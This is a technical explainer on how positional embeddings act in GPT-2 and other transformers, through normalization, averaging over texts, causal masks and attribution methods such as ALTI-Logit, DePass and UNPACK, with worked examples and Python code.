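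The separation isn't complete, however. The main position directions overlap slightly with some of the strongest token directions, as well as heavily with the weakest. At first, this seems to undermine the argument for a small direct effect, since those strong directions account for much of the length of the token embeddings.

The mean token embedding may partly explain this. It is unusually long in GPT-2 small and almost parallel to the strongest token direction. In the entries where positional embeddings are most active, token embeddings tend to have a mean far from zero but vary little from token to token. Any overlap between a positional embedding and this mean adds the same amount to every token's logit, so it cancels in logit differences.

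An invented example with four entries shows the difference. Let the last two entries be the ones that carry position:

- *p* = (0, 0, 3, −1)
- token A = (2, 0, 1, 1)
- token B = (0, 1, 1, 1.1)

If we leave out the gain and centring, the dot products with *p* are 2 for A and 1.9 for B. The cosine between *p* and A is about 0.26, higher than any Gibson found, yet *p* adds only 0.1 more to A than to B before division by the scale.

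The mean can't account for every overlap. The next two strongest token directions largely separate tokens that begin with a space from those that don't. If *p* overlapped with these directions, position would directly favour starting a new word over continuing the current one, or the reverse. Comparing the average shift of the two groups at each position, using the `shift` matrix from the earlier code, would test this.

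Cosines and lengths also depend on the tables' arbitrary zero point. The expression

$$\big(\gamma\odot(e_A-e_B)\big)\cdot(p_i-p_j)$$

where $\gamma$ is the final gain, avoids this problem. It uses only differences between two tokens and between two positions, and dividing it by $s$ gives the change in the direct effect of *p* on their logit difference. The expression applies only to tied embeddings. With a separate unembedding, small overlaps between *p* and the token embeddings wouldn't limit the direct effect of *p*.

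### How the first normalization mixes the embeddings

Even if *e* and *p* were exactly perpendicular, the first layer wouldn't receive them independently. GPT-2 normalizes a copy of their sum before the first attention layer. After folding the fixed parts of this normalization into the attention weights, Kamoda and colleagues write the layer's input as

$$\frac{e+p}{\sigma(e+p)} = \frac{e}{\sigma(e+p)} + \frac{p}{\sigma(e+p)}$$

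where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the sum's entries. As in BERT, both terms share a divisor that depends on the whole sum, so the same word has a smaller token term at a position with a longer *p*. Unlike in BERT, this normalization leaves the direct effects of *e* and *p* unchanged.

Gibson gives an approximation that removes part of this dependence. For vectors centred over the width, $\sigma$ is proportional to the length of the sum, and that length satisfies

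$$\lVert e+p\rVert^2 = \lVert e\rVert^2 + \lVert p\rVert^2 + 2\,e\cdot p$$

If *e* and *p* are nearly perpendicular, the last term is small. If all positional embeddings also have about the same length $C$ (here a length, not Wang's coefficient), then

$$\lVert e+p\rVert \approx \sqrt{\lVert e\rVert^2 + C^2}$$

The right-hand side no longer contains the position. The token term becomes a fixed vector for each token, so an analyst can compute it once for the whole vocabulary. The position term still depends on the token, because a token embedding with a larger norm increases the divisor.

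Gibson's post doesn't give a value for $C$, so the lengths in this table are invented. The last two columns show each term's length as a fraction of the whole normalized vector's length.

| Case | Length of *e* | Length of *p* | Length of the sum | Token term | Position term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical token and position | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Longer token embedding | 6 | 3 | 6.71 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
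| Longer positional embedding | 4 | 9 | 9.85 | 0.41 | 0.91 |

The fractions don't add up to 1 because the terms are perpendicular, but their squares do.

The approximation remains close when its assumptions are slightly wrong. In the first case, a cosine of 0.15 between *e* and *p* would make the length of the sum 5.35 instead of 5, an error of 7%. If *p* were 10% longer, the sum would be less than 4% longer.

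A single value of $C$ does not suit the last row, because it would badly overstate the token term at a position whose vector is three times as long as usual. An analyst should use the actual length of *p* for the first hundred or so positions. Kamoda and colleagues show that such differences affect attention. They trace the first layer's high attention scores for the first token to this normalization, which earlier studies of the weights had often ignored.

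Gibson also suggests that the lengths might be nearly constant because a stable length of *p* keeps position from changing the size of the token term. The mathematics supports this benefit, but the post doesn't test whether it caused the pattern. Training a model without the first normalization could test this. If the lengths of its positional embeddings were still nearly constant, something else would have to explain the pattern, perhaps the later normalizations or the way training limits the size of weights.

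## Estimating a positional component by averaging over texts

Attention and MLP layers can add positional information to the residual stream beyond what GPT-2's position table supplies. For example, an MLP layer could add one vector at early positions and a different one at late positions. The direct effect of *p* would not include that output.

A transformer's layers can learn positional information even without *p*. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) compares models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text. The model without positional encoding reached a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for a model with a learned position table.

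They also trained probes, small networks that predict a token's position from its residual stream. In the model without positional encoding, the stream carried no positional information at first but acquired it within four layers. By the middle layer, the probes predicted position about as well as in the model with a table.

A probe can show that the stream contains positional information, but unlike averaging, it doesn't yield a vector whose contribution to a logit can be calculated. If an analyst runs the model on many texts and averages the streams at position 50, whatever is specific to one text tends to cancel, leaving what the texts share at that position.

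### Splitting the stream into four parts

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, use such averages to split the residual stream at any layer. Let $x_{c,t}$ be the stream at position $t$ in text $c$, for $C$ texts of $T$ tokens each. They write

$$x_{c,t} = \mu + \pi_t + \tau_c + r_{c,t}$$

The four parts are:

- the global mean, $\mu = \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{c,t} x_{c,t}$;
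- the position part, $\pi_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c x_{c,t} - \mu$;
- the text part, $\tau_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t x_{c,t} - \mu$;
- the remainder, $r_{c,t} = x_{c,t} - \mu - \pi_t - \tau_c$.

The equation is exact because the remainder is defined as whatever the other parts don't account for. Statisticians use the same split in two-way analysis of variance.

Here is an invented case with two texts, two positions and a stream one number wide:

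| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Text mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Text B | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Position mean | 7 | 3 | 5 |

The global mean is 5. The position parts are 2 for position 1 and −2 for position 2, and the text parts are 1 for A and −1 for B. The value for text A at position 1 is 9 = 5 + 2 + 1 + 1, where the last 1 is the remainder.

The position part depends on the choice of texts. If we replace text B with one whose values are 5 and 7, the position means become 7 and 5, and the position parts shrink to 1 and −1, even though the model and text A are unchanged.

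In a real model, the text part mostly reflects the topic, and Song and Zhong found that text parts from the same document cluster together. The current token changes at every step, so much of its effect ends up in the remainder. Song and Zhong note that the remainder is not negligible and contains token-specific information, but they don't analyse it in depth.

### Measurements in four models

Song and Zhong applied the split to GPT-2 small, BERT, a 560-million-parameter BLOOM model and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They used 512-token passages from web pages, Wikipedia articles and computer code, with about 6,400 passages for their main measurements. They left out the first token because it attracts so much attention that it distorts the results.

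In GPT-2, the position parts occupied about 11 of the 768 dimensions, averaged over layers, and followed a smooth curve similar to the helix in the position table. To measure smoothness, Song and Zhong computed the cosine between the position parts of every pair of positions and broke the grid of cosines into waves of different frequencies. The ten lowest frequencies in each direction accounted for over 99% of the sum of the grid's squared values. In a small model they trained only on addition problems, the figure was about 50%, so the smooth curve seems to depend on training on ordinary text or code.

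In GPT-2, the position parts were also nearly perpendicular to the text parts. The cosine between them averaged about 0.05, below the random baseline of about 0.1. They were further from perpendicular in the models without *p*, where the cosine averaged about 0.15 for BLOOM and 0.19 to 0.32 for Llama 2.

Song and Zhong measured the size of the position part by comparing its largest singular value with that of the whole stream after subtracting the global mean. The results for GPT-2 depend on both the layer and the texts:

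| Texts | Input | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.974 | 0.631 | 0.480 | 0.075 |
| Wikipedia | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.680 | 0.555 | 0.110 |
| Code | 0.999 | 0.812 | 0.489 | 0.386 | 0.303 | 0.123 |

A value of 1 means only that the direction with the most variation is positional, because the largest singular value measures variation along a single direction. The stream can still contain other information. Suppose position accounts for a variance of 9 along one direction, and differences between texts account for a variance of 1 along each of 700 others. The measure would be 1, but position would account for only about 1.3% of the total variance.

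The drop at the end agrees with Haviv and colleagues, whose probes also became less accurate in the final layers. Song and Zhong suggest that the model no longer needs positional information so close to the output. But they may have overestimated the drop. They used Hugging Face's implementation of GPT-2, which normalizes the last stored vector but not the earlier ones, so the layer 12 figures may describe normalized vectors, unlike the figures for earlier layers.

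### How the average differs from *p*

At GPT-2's input, each stream is *e* + *p*, so the position part is

$$\pi_t^{(0)} = (p_t - \bar p) + (\bar e_t - \bar e)$$

$\bar e_t$ is the average token embedding at position $t$ across the texts, and $\bar p$ and $\bar e$ are averages over all positions in the sample. If the texts start at arbitrary places in documents, the second bracket is close to zero, and averaging recovers the position table apart from a constant vector. If every text starts a new document, the second bracket also reflects the words that usually open a document.

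In BLOOM and Llama 2, only the second bracket exists at the input. The position part there had a relative size of 0.012 in BLOOM and 0.038 in Llama 2 on web pages. Averaging 6,400 unrelated vectors shrinks their random variation to about 0.0125 of its original size, so chance alone could explain BLOOM's figure. At the next layer reported, the position part had grown to about 0.14 in BLOOM and 0.15 in Llama 2, so the layers had begun to add positional information.

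Because averaging is linear, the position part of a sum is the sum of the position parts. After GPT-2's last layer, and before the final normalization, this gives

$$\pi_t = (p_t - \bar p) + (\bar e_t - \bar e) + \sum_{l=1}^{12} \pi_t\big(a^{(l)}\big) + \sum_{l=1}^{12} \pi_t\big(m^{(l)}\big)$$

where $\pi_t(a^{(l)})$ is the average output of attention layer $l$ at position $t$ minus its average over all positions, and likewise for the MLP outputs. An analyst can therefore calculate how much of the final position part comes directly from *p*.

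In GPT-2, *p* is probably a small share of the position part after the first layer. Song and Zhong found that, on a sequence of random tokens, the average vector was about 11 times as long after the first layer as at the input, and about 110 times as long at the end. The vectors at later layers were also nearly perpendicular to the input. The position part remains large in this much longer stream, while *p* keeps its original length, so the layers must have added most of the position part. Some of what they added is an indirect effect of *p*, and some might have been added without *p*, but averages can't separate the two.

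### How a causal mask reveals position

Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the causal mask, which stops a token from using later tokens, lets a model estimate how many tokens came before the current one. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) explains how this could happen even before training.

In a newly initialized model, all attention scores are close to zero, so softmax gives every available token nearly the same weight. A head with $m$ tokens available therefore averages $m$ value vectors. If these vectors are independent and their entries have variance $v$, then

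$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{v}{m}$$

With $v = 1$, the variance is 1 at the first token, 0.25 at the fourth and 0.01 at the hundredth. Later layers could use this decrease to estimate position, although adjacent positions are harder to distinguish further into the text. Haviv and colleagues' probes were also less accurate later in a text.

Chi and colleagues tested a randomly initialized, untrained model on random input vectors. A probe still predicted positions in a 512-token sequence better than a constant guess of the middle position, and its predictions improved with more layers. In a trained model without positional encoding, the lowest layer showed the shrinkage, but higher layers deviated from it.

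A model like BERT can't infer position this way because every token can attend to the whole text, so every average covers the same number of tokens. When Haviv and colleagues trained such a model without positional encoding, its perplexity was 147, compared with about 4 with learned positional embeddings.

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, argue that variance alone doesn't explain what trained models do. They trained small models on tasks such as reversing a string of digits and found that vector length often stopped tracking position in the trained layers. They propose that models can also use the similarity of nearby vectors, which comes from averaging nearly the same set of tokens. If the value vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and attention is uniform, the cosine between the averages of the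 first $m$ and the first $n$ tokens is

$$\sqrt{m/n} \qquad (m < n)$$

This gives 0.95 for 10 and 11 tokens but 0.5 for 10 and 40. In the models of Zuo and colleagues, the nearer of two earlier positions was more similar about half the time at the input, which is chance. After the first layer, it was more similar at least 80% of the time.

Averaging over texts can erase positional signals. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that with uniform attention and no fixed first token, the average attention output is the same at every position. The positional component is then zero, even if a probe can infer position from the variance within each text. A small positional component is therefore weak evidence that the residual stream lacks positional information.

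### From unequal attention to a position part

Dong and colleagues also explain how a position part can arise without *p*. Suppose half of all tokens have a value of 1 and half have −1, and a head gives each token of the first kind three times the weight. At the first position, where only one token is available, the average output over many texts is 0. It is 0.25 with two tokens available and about 0.34 with three. It approaches 0.5 as more tokens become available, because nearly every text then contains both kinds and the head gives more weight to one. The average output therefore depends on position and changes fastest at the start.

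A fixed first token, such as the special token that many models put before every text, can have a similar effect even with uniform attention. If its value vector is $v_0$ and the other tokens have an average value of $\bar v$, the average output with $m$ tokens available is

$$\bar v + \frac{v_0 - \bar v}{m}$$

The second term is the same in every text, so averaging over texts preserves it.

Dong and colleagues continued training TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, using several kinds of positional encoding or none. They averaged the residual streams over 32,000 texts. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had distinctive position vectors, but by layer 7 the vectors differed across all positions.

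In the version without positional encoding, later positions depended heavily on those first few tokens. When Dong and colleagues removed the position vectors of the first four tokens from the values that attention averages, perplexity rose from 7.56 to over 1,000. Doing the same for roughly the next 250 tokens raised it only to 13.36.

### Rotary models and models that lose their encoding

Rotary encoding gives attention only the distance between two tokens, yet rotary models also come to represent absolute position. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) predicted attention scores from distance alone in models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families, then measured how much the prediction improved when they added the two absolute positions. Adding them explained an additional 1.4 to 1.8% of the variance on average,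 but 24% in one Mistral head.

They trace the effect to the causal mask and to positional information in the residual stream. To separate the two, they removed the mask and attributed the remaining effect to the stream. The remaining effect was 35% of the original in Llama-3.2-3B, 9% in Qwen-2.5-3B and 12% in Mistral-7B.

These shares are uncertain. According to the preprint, Mistral's remaining share also rises from about 50% in the first layer to almost 90% by layer 25, which is hard to reconcile with 12% overall. Removing the mask also runs the model under a condition that was absent from its training.

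In a more direct experiment with the causal mask removed, they replaced the start token's embedding in Llama-3.2-3B, which reduced the remaining effect at the first five positions by 40%. With the mask in place, the first token can attend only to itself, so its residual stream is identical in every text that begins with the same token. In Llama-3.2-3B, the length of that vector grows from about 1 to nearly 600, roughly 14 times the typical length at other positions. Averages that include the first token can therefore reflect this one vector more than position in general.

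Researchers can also remove a model's rotary encoding late in training. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with rotary encoding for 14,000 steps, then removed the encoding and trained for 2,000 more. The model matched the perplexity of one that kept the encoding for all 16,000 steps, whereas a model trained without any encoding from the start did worse. They argue that positional attention patterns develop slowly without an explicit encoding, so the encoding matters most during training.

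The finished model then has to derive position from the causal mask and the text. Gelberg and colleagues prove that this fails completely when every token in the input is the same. Without positional encoding, attention averages identical vectors, so the model produces the same output at every position.

### Texts longer than the training window

Dong and colleagues used position vectors to study why models fail on texts longer than those in training. They trained their TinyLlama versions on windows of 2,048 tokens and tested them on texts of up to 8,192. In the two versions whose perplexity stayed stable, the position vectors beyond position 2,048 stayed close to those from inside the window. In the others, the vectors changed rapidly past that point.

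An intervention supports the idea that unfamiliar position vectors cause the failure, which this correlation alone doesn't show. In the version without positional encoding, Dong and colleagues stretched the position vectors from inside the window over a longer range and substituted them at layer 4. On 4,096-token stretches of books, perplexity fell from over 1,000 to 15.58. At 8,192 tokens, it was still 73.79, compared with 46.59 for an existing method that rescales attention scores.

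Gelberg and colleagues report that their converted models could retrieve information from texts twice as long as the training window without training on longer texts. Dong and colleagues also started from a rotary model, but their version without positional encoding failed at that length, so removing the encoding alone may not be enough.

### Projecting the position part onto a logit difference

An analyst can multiply the position part by the unembedding, just like any other vector in the final stream. With $u$ as the direction that favours token A over token B, and leaving out centring and the final bias, the logit difference is

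$$\frac{u\cdot x_{c,t}}{s} = \frac{u\cdot\mu + u\cdot\pi_t + u\cdot\tau_c + u\cdot r_{c,t}}{s}$$

where $s$ is the frozen scale from the run. Suppose the numbers in the two-text example are values of $u\cdot x$, and $s$ is 2. For text A at position 1, the logit difference is 4.5, made up of 2.5 from the global mean, 1 from position, 0.5 from the text and 0.5 from the remainder. If $u\cdot(p_1-\bar p)$ is 0.4, *p* directly supplies 0.2 of the 1 logit from position. The layers supply the other 0.8, provided the average token embedding doesn't vary with position.

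The code below compares the two quantities for GPT-2. It reuses the model and the tokens `A` and `B` from the earlier examples. Each row of `tokens` holds one text of at least 102 tokens.

```python
name = "blocks.11.hook_resid_post"
_, runs = model.run_with_cache(tokens, return_type=None,
                               names_filter=name)
x = runs[name][:, 1:]              # leave out the first token

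pos = x.mean(dim=0) - x.mean(dim=(0, 1))
p = model.W_pos[1:x.shape[1] + 1]
p = p - p.mean(dim=0)

u = model.W_U[:, A] - model.W_U[:, B]
print((pos @ u)[[1, 10, 100]])
print((p @ u)[[1, 10, 100]])
```

The first output is how much the whole position part favors A over B at positions 2, 11 and 101. The second is how much of that comes directly from *p*. Both are values before division by the scale.

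The scale differs between texts, so dividing the average $u\cdot x$ by the average scale doesn't give the average logit difference. If two texts both have $u\cdot x$ = 6 but scales of 2 and 6, their logit differences are 3 and 1, which average 2. Dividing 6 by the average scale of 4 gives 1.5. To avoid this, an analyst can divide each stream by its own scale before averaging. The projected position part is then exactly the average logit difference at that position minus the average over all positions.

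Dong and colleagues similarly multiplied last-layer position vectors by the unembedding. In Llama-3-8B, the resulting logits were almost the same throughout the training window, but in texts approaching twice that length, their similarity to the logits from within the window fell to 0.88. The position vectors included the global mean, which can make logits look alike even when position changes the preference between two particular tokens. A logit difference calculated from $\pi_t$ avoids this problem because $\pi_t$ leaves out the global mean.

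The projected value also has a sampling error. If the logit difference at one position varies between texts with a standard deviation of 3 logits, the average over 100 independent texts has a standard error of 0.3, which could easily hide a small effect of position. With 10,000 texts, the standard error falls to 0.03.

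## Tracing the embeddings through attention and MLP layers

Averages over texts indicate that GPT-2's layers write most of the positional component, but they can't show how much of it the layers computed from *p*. Direct logit attribution can't show this either, because it assigns each vector to the component that wrote it last. If an attention head copies an earlier token's embedding to the final position, this method attributes the whole contribution to the head and none to the embedding.

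In Gemma 2B, an open model from Google, for example, attention in layer 15 contributes much more to the logit of " Paris" than to those of other capitals on a prompt about the capital of France. Head 6 of that layer does this by attending to " France", and the largest part of what it uses from that position is the token embedding of " France". Direct attribution correctly identifies layer 15 as the layer that added the vector to the residual stream, but an analyst has to split the head's output among its inputs to learn that the content came from a token embedding.

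Repeating this split through every layer traces the output back to the embeddings. Because attention and MLP layers are nonlinear, no single way of splitting them is correct. Every method must either hold part of the computation fixed or adopt a rule for dividing it.

### The four parts of an attention score

In GPT-2's first layer, the residual stream is still *e* + *p*. With normalization included, the score between the current position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ is

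$$S_{ij} = \frac{(e_i+p_i)\,W_{QK}\,(e_j+p_j)^\top}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the divisors of the first normalization, $d_h$ is the width of the head (64 in GPT-2 small), and the embeddings are already centred. With the divisors fixed at their actual values, the score has the same four parts as in models that use position vectors only for queries and keys:

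| Part | Product | Pattern it could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Token–token | $e_i W_{QK}\, e_j^\top$ | A closing bracket attends to an opening bracket |
| Token–position | $e_i W_{QK}\, p_j^\top$ | A full stop attends to the start of the text |
| Position–token | $p_i W_{QK}\, e_j^\top$ | Late positions attend more to names |
| Position–position | $p_i W_{QK}\, p_j^\top$ | Every position attends to the one before it |

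Elhage and colleagues found that their one-layer models tended to have a few heads that strongly preferred certain relative positions. They explain how a head can do this when the position vectors are sinusoidal. In two dimensions, let $p_i = (\cos\omega i, \sin\omega i)$ and let $W_{QK}$ rotate by the angle $\omega$. The position–position part is then

$$p_i W_{QK}\, p_j^\top = \cos\big(\omega(i-j-1)\big)$$

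which is highest at $j = i-1$, the previous token. The main wave in GPT-2 small's position table is too slow to do this alone. With a period of about 512 positions, the cosine falls by less than 0.01% from one position to the next, so it can favour a neighbourhood but not a single token.

GPT-2 also adds a bias to each query and key. The query bias creates two more parts, one with the token keys and one with the position keys. The key bias adds the same amount to every score in a row, which softmax ignores. For GPT-2 small, the following code prints the six parts for the last position, using the model and stored run from the earlier examples:

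```python
h = 0
scale = cache["blocks.0.ln1.hook_scale"][0]
e = cache["hook_embed"][0] / scale
p = cache["hook_pos_embed"][0] / scale
Q, K = model.W_Q[0, h], model.W_K[0, h]

queries = {"token": e[-1] @ Q, "position": p[-1] @ Q,
           "bias": model.b_Q[0, h]}
keys = {"token": e @ K, "position": p @ K}

for a, q in queries.items():
    for b, k in keys.items():
        print(a, b, k @ q / model.cfg.d_head ** 0.5)
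```

Each line has one number per key position, and only differences within a line matter.

The four parts depend on the constant vector that the token and position tables can exchange. Comparing two earlier positions $j$ and $k$ removes some of this dependence. If their divisors are equal, their scores differ in proportion to

$$(e_i+p_i)\,W_{QK}\,(e_j-e_k)^\top + (e_i+p_i)\,W_{QK}\,(p_j-p_k)^\top$$

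Adding a constant vector to every token embedding and subtracting it from every positional embedding leaves both terms unchanged, so an analyst can say how far the earlier tokens, or their positions, favour $j$ over $k$. Splitting the query into token and positional parts as well requires a zero point, such as the mean embeddings.

### A positional effect with no direct contribution

Suppose a head at the last position can attend to two earlier tokens. With an attention weight of 1, the first token's value vector would add 2 to the logit difference between tokens A and B, and the second token's would subtract 2. The two tokens have equal token–token scores, but the first has a position–position score of 3 and the second has a score of 0. The token–position and position–token scores are zero for both.

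Softmax gives the first token a weight of $e^3/(e^3+1)$, where $e$ is the mathematical constant, or 0.953. The second gets 0.047. The head therefore adds

$$0.953\times 2 - 0.047\times 2 \approx 1.81$$

which multiplies the odds of A against B by about six. Without the positional part, both weights would be 0.5 and the head would add 0. Position is therefore responsible for a change of 1.81 logits, even if *p* is perpendicular to every unembedding vector and has no direct effect at all.

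The effects of a score's parts on the output are not additive, even though the score is the sum of those parts. If the token–token scores also favoured the first token by 3, the head would add 1.99. Removing either part would still leave 1.81, so each would appear to contribute only 0.18, even though either can produce 1.81 by itself.

### Carrying both embeddings through the values

Freezing the attention weights, as in the term-importance analysis of Elhage and colleagues, makes a head's output linear in the vectors it averages. For a first-layer head in GPT-2, the output at position $i$ then splits into

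$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,\frac{e_j W_{OV}}{\sigma_j} + \sum_j A_{ij}\,\frac{p_j W_{OV}}{\sigma_j}$$

plus constants from the biases. The first sum carries token embeddings forward and the second carries positional embeddings.

In the two-token example, suppose the first token's +2 consists of 1.9 from *e* and 0.1 from *p*, and the second token's −2 consists of −2.2 from *e* and 0.2 from *p*. With the weights frozen at 0.953 and 0.047, the token embeddings contribute 1.71 logits and the positional embeddings 0.10. The split is exact, but it counts only the part of *p*'s effect that passes through the values. Position also set the attention weights, and without that effect the head would have added nothing.

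Elhage and colleagues studied a two-layer model with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token after it. An earlier head moves information about each token one position forward, and the induction head uses this information in its keys. Paths in which one head's output passed through another head's values reduced the loss very little. Tracing this model with frozen attention weights would show which token the induction head copied but not how it found that token.

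Elhage and colleagues point out that models with *p* in the residual stream can build induction heads in another way. A head can attend to the current token's earlier occurrence and copy the positional embedding from there to the current position. A later head can then use this vector in its query to attend to the position just after that occurrence. Here *p* is first copied through a head's values and then affects a later head's attention weights, so an analysis with frozen attention would capture only the first step.

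### ALTI-Logit and mixing proportions

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) applied ALTI-Logit, an early method for tracing logits back to input tokens, to GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. The method first splits each attention layer's direct contribution to a logit among the positions the layer attended to. The streams at those positions already contain information from other tokens, so the method then estimates the proportion of each stream that came from each input token.

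Let $\Delta_{l,j}$ be the amount that layer $l$ adds to the logit by attending to position $j$, and let $M^{(l-1)}_{j,s}$ be the estimated proportion of input token $s$ in the stream there. The token's contribution is

$$\sum_l \sum_j \Delta_{l,j}\, M^{(l-1)}_{j,s}$$

In Ferrando and colleagues' example, two positions add 10 and 4 logits to the prediction " time". The input token "upon" makes up half of the residual stream at the first of these positions and a quarter at the second, so its share is 5 + 1 = 6 logits.

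They tested the method on sentences where a grammatical rule identifies the word that should determine the answer. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small gave " has" a logit 3.1 higher than " have", and ALTI-Logit traced this mainly to "report". Across their tests, it ranked the relevant words higher than did gradient-based methods or deleting words one at a time. A simpler version without mixing proportions did about as well overall, but ALTI-Logit did better when the relevant word was far from the prediction. These results are only indirect evidence about the model, because it could choose the right verb for a reason other than the grammatical rule.

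ALTI-Logit doesn't separate token from position. Each input token has one starting vector, and a single proportion describes how much of that vector remains. The proportions also don't reflect which part of a stream a head uses. If half of a stream came from "upon" but the head used only the other half, the method would still credit "upon" with half of the head's contribution. Separate proportions for *e* and *p* would have the same problem, since a head can copy one without the other. The method doesn't trace the MLP layers' contributions to any token, but keeps them as a separate term.

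### DePass and the output of MLP layers

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also traces MLP outputs. It splits the residual stream at each position into components that add up to it, then passes each component through the rest of the model, keeping normalization divisors and attention weights at their values from the actual run. The components' contributions add up exactly to the logit.

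The MLP layers need a further rule because a neuron responds to the whole stream at once. DePass fixes each neuron's output and divides it among the components. If $f_k$ is the vector of neuron $k$'s input weights and $h_m$ is component $m$, that component gets the share

$$\alpha_{m,k} = \frac{\exp(f_k\cdot h_m)}{\sum_{m'}\exp(f_k\cdot h_{m'})}$$

of the neuron's output.

Suppose two components have dot products of 3 and −1 with a neuron's input weights, and the neuron's output is their sum, 2. DePass attributes 1.96 of this output to the first component and 0.04 to the second. The second component's share is positive even though that component lowered the output from 3 to 2.

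The shares also depend on how many components there are. A component that doesn't affect the neuron has a dot product of 0, and exp(0) is 1, so it still gets a share. If one component has a dot product of 3 and 99 others have 0, the one that activated the neuron gets only 17% of the neuron's output.

Hong and colleagues' figures show a related effect. When the tokens "Catal" and "onia" are separate components, they contribute 6.16 and 1.27 logits to a prediction, or 7.43 together. When the whole word is one component, it contributes 6.38. Similarly, if an input vector were split into *e* and *p*, their contributions might not add up to what DePass assigns to the undivided vector.

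The DePass paper acknowledges that its softmax rule for dividing the neurons' outputs is a heuristic and defends it by its results. On factual prompts in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, removing the 10% of tokens that DePass ranked highest changed the correct answer's probability by an average of 80.8%. With two linear rules in place of the softmax, the average changes were 64.8% and 59.4%.

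DePass outperformed other methods in some tests but not all. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, removing DePass's highest-ranked tokens had a larger effect than removing those chosen by gradient or attention methods, but keeping only the highest-ranked tokens gave similar results for all the methods. In another test, Hong and colleagues masked words that had misled a model into a false answer. On one dataset, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.16% to 43.13%, compared with 25.68% for an earlier masking method. The earlier method did better on a second dataset, TruthfulQA, for both smaller Qwen2 models.

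All of these models use rotary encoding, which adds no *p* to the stream, and DePass starts with one undivided vector per token. The method accepts any split that adds up to the stream, so for GPT-2 an analyst could start with two components per position and trace *p* through values and MLP layers. Because DePass freezes the attention weights, it would still leave out *p*'s effect on where heads attend, which was the whole positional effect in the two-token example.

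### A lookup graph with query and key branches

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) presents UNPACK, an algorithm that gives credit for attention weights. It starts with each component's direct contribution to a logit and works backwards. It treats an attention head and an MLP layer as the same kind of operation, a lookup that computes scores, turns them into weights, and uses the weights to combine values. UNPACK keeps the weights at their values from the actual run, but traces each score to the components that produced it.

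For an attention head, the steps are:

1. Divide the head's credit among the positions it attended to, according to what each contributed to the output.
2. Divide each position's credit equally among a query branch, a key branch and a value branch.
3. Divide each branch's credit among the earlier components that supplied its vector.
4. Repeat for those components until all the credit reaches the input embeddings.

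An MLP layer has a single branch. UNPACK divides the layer's credit first among its neurons and then among the components that supplied each neuron's input.

Chen and colleagues checked these routes in GPT-2 small on prompts like the one about John and Mary. Earlier research had shown that, on such prompts, heads that suppress the repeated name act on the queries of heads that copy a name to the output. UNPACK ranked the suppressing heads first in the query branch but tenth in the key branch, as expected from this mechanism.

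In another known route, heads that detect the repeated name pass a positional signal into the suppressing heads' values. When Chen and colleagues left first-layer heads out of the ranking, UNPACK found this connection in at least 95% of cases and ranked it first or second. It couldn't report how much of the credit came from *p*, because it treats the input embedding as a single component.

Separating the two would be easy at that last step, since the scores are linear in each component, but the result would be partly arbitrary. In the two-token example, the head contributes 1.81 logits, and the first token's share is 1.91. A third of that share, 0.64, goes to the key branch. *p* gets all of the 0.64 if both token–token scores are 0, but only half if both are 3. The attention weights and the prediction are the same in either case, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the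 softmax output. Subtracting the average score over positions before dividing the credit would remove this arbitrariness.

The equal division among branches is also a convention. A third of a head's credit goes through the query branch even if the head would have attended to the same position under almost any query.

Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK on 300 sentences by setting input embeddings to zero in order of their credit, once starting from the highest and once from the lowest. They then measured the area between the two curves of the target token's probability. UNPACK scored 0.085, three existing methods scored 0.084, 0.066 and 0.049, and a random order scored −0.001. UNPACK therefore ranks tokens about as well as the best existing method tested, but the test doesn't measure any split of credit within a token's embedding.

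Chen and colleagues found that first-layer heads got high credit on every prompt, including control prompts with no repeated name, while the heads known to handle the repetition lost much of their credit on those controls. They suggest that the first-layer heads act like a bias, contributing to every prediction without distinguishing between prompts. An embedding could do the same, and its credit on a single prompt wouldn't show this, so any credit assigned near the input should be interpreted with caution.

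### Integrated gradients with two baselines

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, needs no special rules for attention or MLP layers. It gradually changes the input from a baseline to its actual value and adds up the resulting changes in the output. With separate baselines $e'_j$ and $p'_j$ for the two embeddings at position $j$, it splits the change in a logit difference $F$ into

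$$F(x)-F(x') = \sum_j (e_j-e'_j)\cdot g_j + \sum_j (p_j-p'_j)\cdot g_j$$

where $x$ contains the sums *e* + *p* at all positions, $x'$ contains the baseline sums, and

$$g_j = \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_j} F\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt$$

The vector $g_j$ is the average gradient of the output with respect to the input at position $j$. The same $g_j$ appears in both sums because the model receives only the sum *e* + *p*, so the same change to either has the same effect on the output. Analysts approximate the integral by averaging gradients at, for example, 50 points along the path.

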